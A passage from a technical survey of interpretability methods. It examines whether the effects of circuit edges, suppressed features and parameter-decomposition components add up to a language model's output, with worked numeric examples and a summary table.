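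The effects of two units in the earlier layer still add after a proportional correction, because the correction reduces both by the same fraction. The residual stream is still an exact sum of the layers' outputs, but some terms only cancel parts of others, so one can't treat what a layer writes as a lasting contribution to the output.

### AND, OR and ADDER relations in a circuit

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* tries to sort the edges of a circuit by how they combine, using two opposite kinds of patching. Noising, the ordinary kind, puts a signal from a contrasting prompt into a normal run. Denoising restores one edge's normal signal in a run on the contrasting prompt. If two edges lead into the same component, how they combine determines which kind of patching has an effect.

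| Relation | Noising one edge | Denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Large effect | Little or no effect |
| OR | Little or no effect | Large effect |
| ADDER | Large effect | Large effect |

The method therefore builds one circuit by noising and another by denoising. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. Most circuit searches use noising alone, so they can miss OR edges.

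The paper tested this sorting in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object task by removing one or two edges into the same component, 30 times for each component. Removing two AND edges had about the same effect as removing one. Removing one OR edge had little effect. Removing two ADDER edges had a much larger effect than removing one. ADDER relations contributed the most to the output overall.

AND edges usually came from components with different functions. Induction heads, for example, needed signals both from heads that detect repeated tokens and from heads that attend to the previous token. OR edges nearly always came from components with the same function, which suggests that these components back each other up. ADDER edges covered the longest distances and often combined shallow layers with deep ones.

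This suggests that a large part of the circuit is roughly additive, but it doesn't establish exact addition. The paper measures effects by KL divergence, which grows roughly with the square of a small change in the output scores. If two edges have equal effects on the scores and those effects add exactly, the two together would therefore raise the divergence about four times as much as one alone. The removal test also partly repeats the experiment used to sort the edges.

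The three categories cannot represent partial interactions. In the small network at (2, 1), with zero as the contrasting value, removing h₂ lowers y by 1, but restoring h₂ alone has no effect, so the method would classify it as an AND edge. Removing h₁ lowers y by 4 and restoring it alone raises y by 3, so h₁ would be an ADDER edge, which leaves h₂ as the only member of the AND relation.

The proportions of AND, OR and ADDER edges also depend on how the search works. A greedy search, which removes edges one by one, found nearly equal numbers of each. A method that learns which edges to keep found far more ADDER edges. Sorting edges into the three kinds works best when the noising and denoising circuits have the same number of edges. Otherwise it mislabels some ADDER edges as AND or OR.

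### Features that are off because something suppresses them

Adding up the active features can also leave out a feature whose inactivity helps explain the answer. Ameisen and colleagues describe a circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for known names suppress "can't answer" features. When the model is asked about Michael Jordan, the "can't answer" features are off, so an attribution graph doesn't show them by default. The graph can show what supports an answer about basketball without showing why the model attempted an answer.

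Suppose a question adds 1 to the input of a "can't answer" feature, and a known name subtracts 2. The feature's activation is 1 for the question alone, and 0 for the name alone, for both together and for neither. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. On the prompt with both, the feature contributes nothing to the sum, although removing the name would activate it.

Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a known person, Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". Such comparisons require some idea of what to look for. The researchers also suggest listing the inactive features that would switch on after a single ablation, but this list could miss features with backup suppressors. If two name features each contributed −2 in the example, ablating either one would leave an input of −1, and the "can't answer" feature would stay off.

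Reading the connections directly from the transcoder's weights has a related problem. Keeping only connections between features that are often active together also removes important ones, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is rarely active at the same time as it.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition uses units made of weights instead of activations. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). APD treats all the network's weights as one long vector and learns several vectors of the same length, called components, that add up to it. One component can include weights from several layers. For each batch of inputs, APD uses only the components that seem to contribute most, so training favors components that do one job each.

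Each APD component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Later in 2025, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which uses smaller parts that each belong to one weight matrix. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Riggs, 2025) applied SPD to a toy model of induction and to one layer of GPT-2 Small.

The first decomposition of a full language model came in April 2026, when Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, presented adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They write each weight matrix as

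W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each term uvᵀ is a subcomponent, which measures how far the incoming vector extends along v and writes the result in the direction u. Δ is the remainder, so the subcomponents and Δ always sum exactly to the original weights. One can group subcomponents that tend to matter on the same tokens into units that span several layers. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a method for this but seldom used it, because most subcomponents were already interpretable on their own.

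A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where g is its importance and r is any number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. The model's output should stay nearly the same whatever the values of r. VPD chooses some of these values at random and searches for others that do as much damage as possible. It also penalizes importance, so that few subcomponents count as necessary.

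Removing all the unimportant parts together would be a weaker test. If one part adds 3 to a score and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so VPD has to count both as important. The requirement also excludes decompositions that work like a lookup table, where each training input has its own part that happens to give the right output, because such parts would interfere with one another if several were on at once.

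The model in this experiment has four layers and 67 million parameters. Bushnaq and colleagues split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use. On average, 205 were important for each token. The original model had a prediction loss of 2.71. When they set the unimportant subcomponents to random strengths and removed Δ, the loss was 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. When they kept only the subcomponents with importance above 0.5, the loss was 3.02, which the original had reached after 8% of its training.

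With all four MLP blocks replaced, VPD predicted better than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when all the methods used the same training objective.

### Whether the parts' effects add

Parts that sum to the weights need not have effects that sum to the output. Suppose we split the weights into k₁ in the small network into one part that reads h₁ and another that reads h₂. At (2, 1), k₁ is 1.5 with both parts, 0.5 with only the part that reads h₁, and 0 with only the part that reads h₂ or with neither. The interaction at k₁ is therefore 1.5 − 0.5 − 0 = 1, which contributes 2 to the output.

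The contributions of different parts can fail to add even without thresholds. In the linear network y = w₂w₁x, suppose one part holds w₁ and another holds w₂. Neither produces any output alone, so they have an AND relation. The contributions of subcomponents from the same matrix add exactly at that matrix's output, because multiplying a vector by a sum of matrices gives the sum of the separate products, but they aren't guaranteed to add later in the network.

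VPD's training tests one kind of addition. If every combination of unimportant parts can change without affecting the output, then each part's effect is zero and so is every joint effect. This holds only roughly in practice. A 20-step search for the most damaging strengths gave an average KL divergence from the original model's predictions of 0.83, and a 320-step search gave 40.2. These figures don't show whether many tiny effects added up or the parts interacted. Bushnaq and colleagues would like a more robust decomposition, but not a completely robust one, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts that do nothing useful.

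The important parts are not tested this way, because they always stay fully on. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to combine explanations of different inputs by taking the union of their important parts. This union should still give the right output on each input, but it would do so even if the parts within each explanation interacted strongly.

They made a preliminary estimate of interactions between subcomponents that feed the same MLP neurons. For each pair, they multiplied how much the subcomponents' weights overlap on the same neurons by how often both are important with large activations on the same token. The estimate is scaled so that a subcomponent's overlap with itself is 1. Suppose one subcomponent feeds four neurons equally, and a second feeds one of these just as strongly. If the second is equally active on a tenth of the tokens where the first is active, the estimate is 0.25 × 0.1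 = 0.025.

Most pairs in the first MLP block scored far below 1. Many of the high-scoring pairs were subcomponents in the same group, or included one of a few subcomponents that overlapped with nearly all the others. The second MLP block had an especially large number of high scores, which Bushnaq and colleagues think may mean they decomposed that layer poorly.

The overlap in neurons is a graded version of a condition that Sharkey, a coauthor of this work, set in 2022 for directions among codes. Low overlap makes interactions at these neurons less likely. But the estimate doesn't measure how much any interaction changes the output, and it leaves out interactions between different layers. Bushnaq and colleagues call the measure crude and leave the question open.

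Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, apply a newer method to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B. They decompose weights and activations together and tie each part of the weights to the features it reads or writes, which narrows down the many ways to split a matrix into a sum. They train the parts to reconstruct the computation at the matrix itself, where the parts are certain to add, so an accurate reconstruction there is not evidence that effects on the final output add. They also combine the parts into circuits and recover mechanisms from the indirect object task.

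### Which units add, and over what range

The table separates addition that follows from the mathematics from what experiments have found when later gates or attention patterns were free to change.

| Unit | Where effects add exactly | What experiments found |
|---|---|---|
| Directions among codes | No general guarantee | Sharkey proposed them without a test |
| Units in one layer of a ReLU network | Changes that leave all later gates the same | In the small network, setting two units to zero gives an interaction of 1 |
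| Paths | One input, with its gates frozen | Deleting modules can switch later gates |
| Attention and MLP blocks | Direct contributions on one run, with normalization fixed | Later blocks restored about 70% of the lost score in Chinchilla's middle layers |
| Edges between components | No general guarantee | In GPT-2 Small, ADDER relations contributed most on the tasks tested |
| Transcoder features | Inputs to a later feature on one prompt, with attention and normalization frozen | Predicted responses got worse over several layers |
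| Parts of the weights | The output of their own matrix | Overlap was low for most pairs in one MLP block, but nobody measured the effect on the output |

No experiment in the table measured the four-run interaction for a large sample of learned multi-layer units. Doing so would take a lot of compute, because a single token with 205 important subcomponents has 20,910 pairs.

Testing every pair might still not be enough. Suppose the output is ReLU(A + B + C − 2), and each unit is either 0 or 1. The interaction between A and B is 0 when C is 0, but 1 when C is 1.
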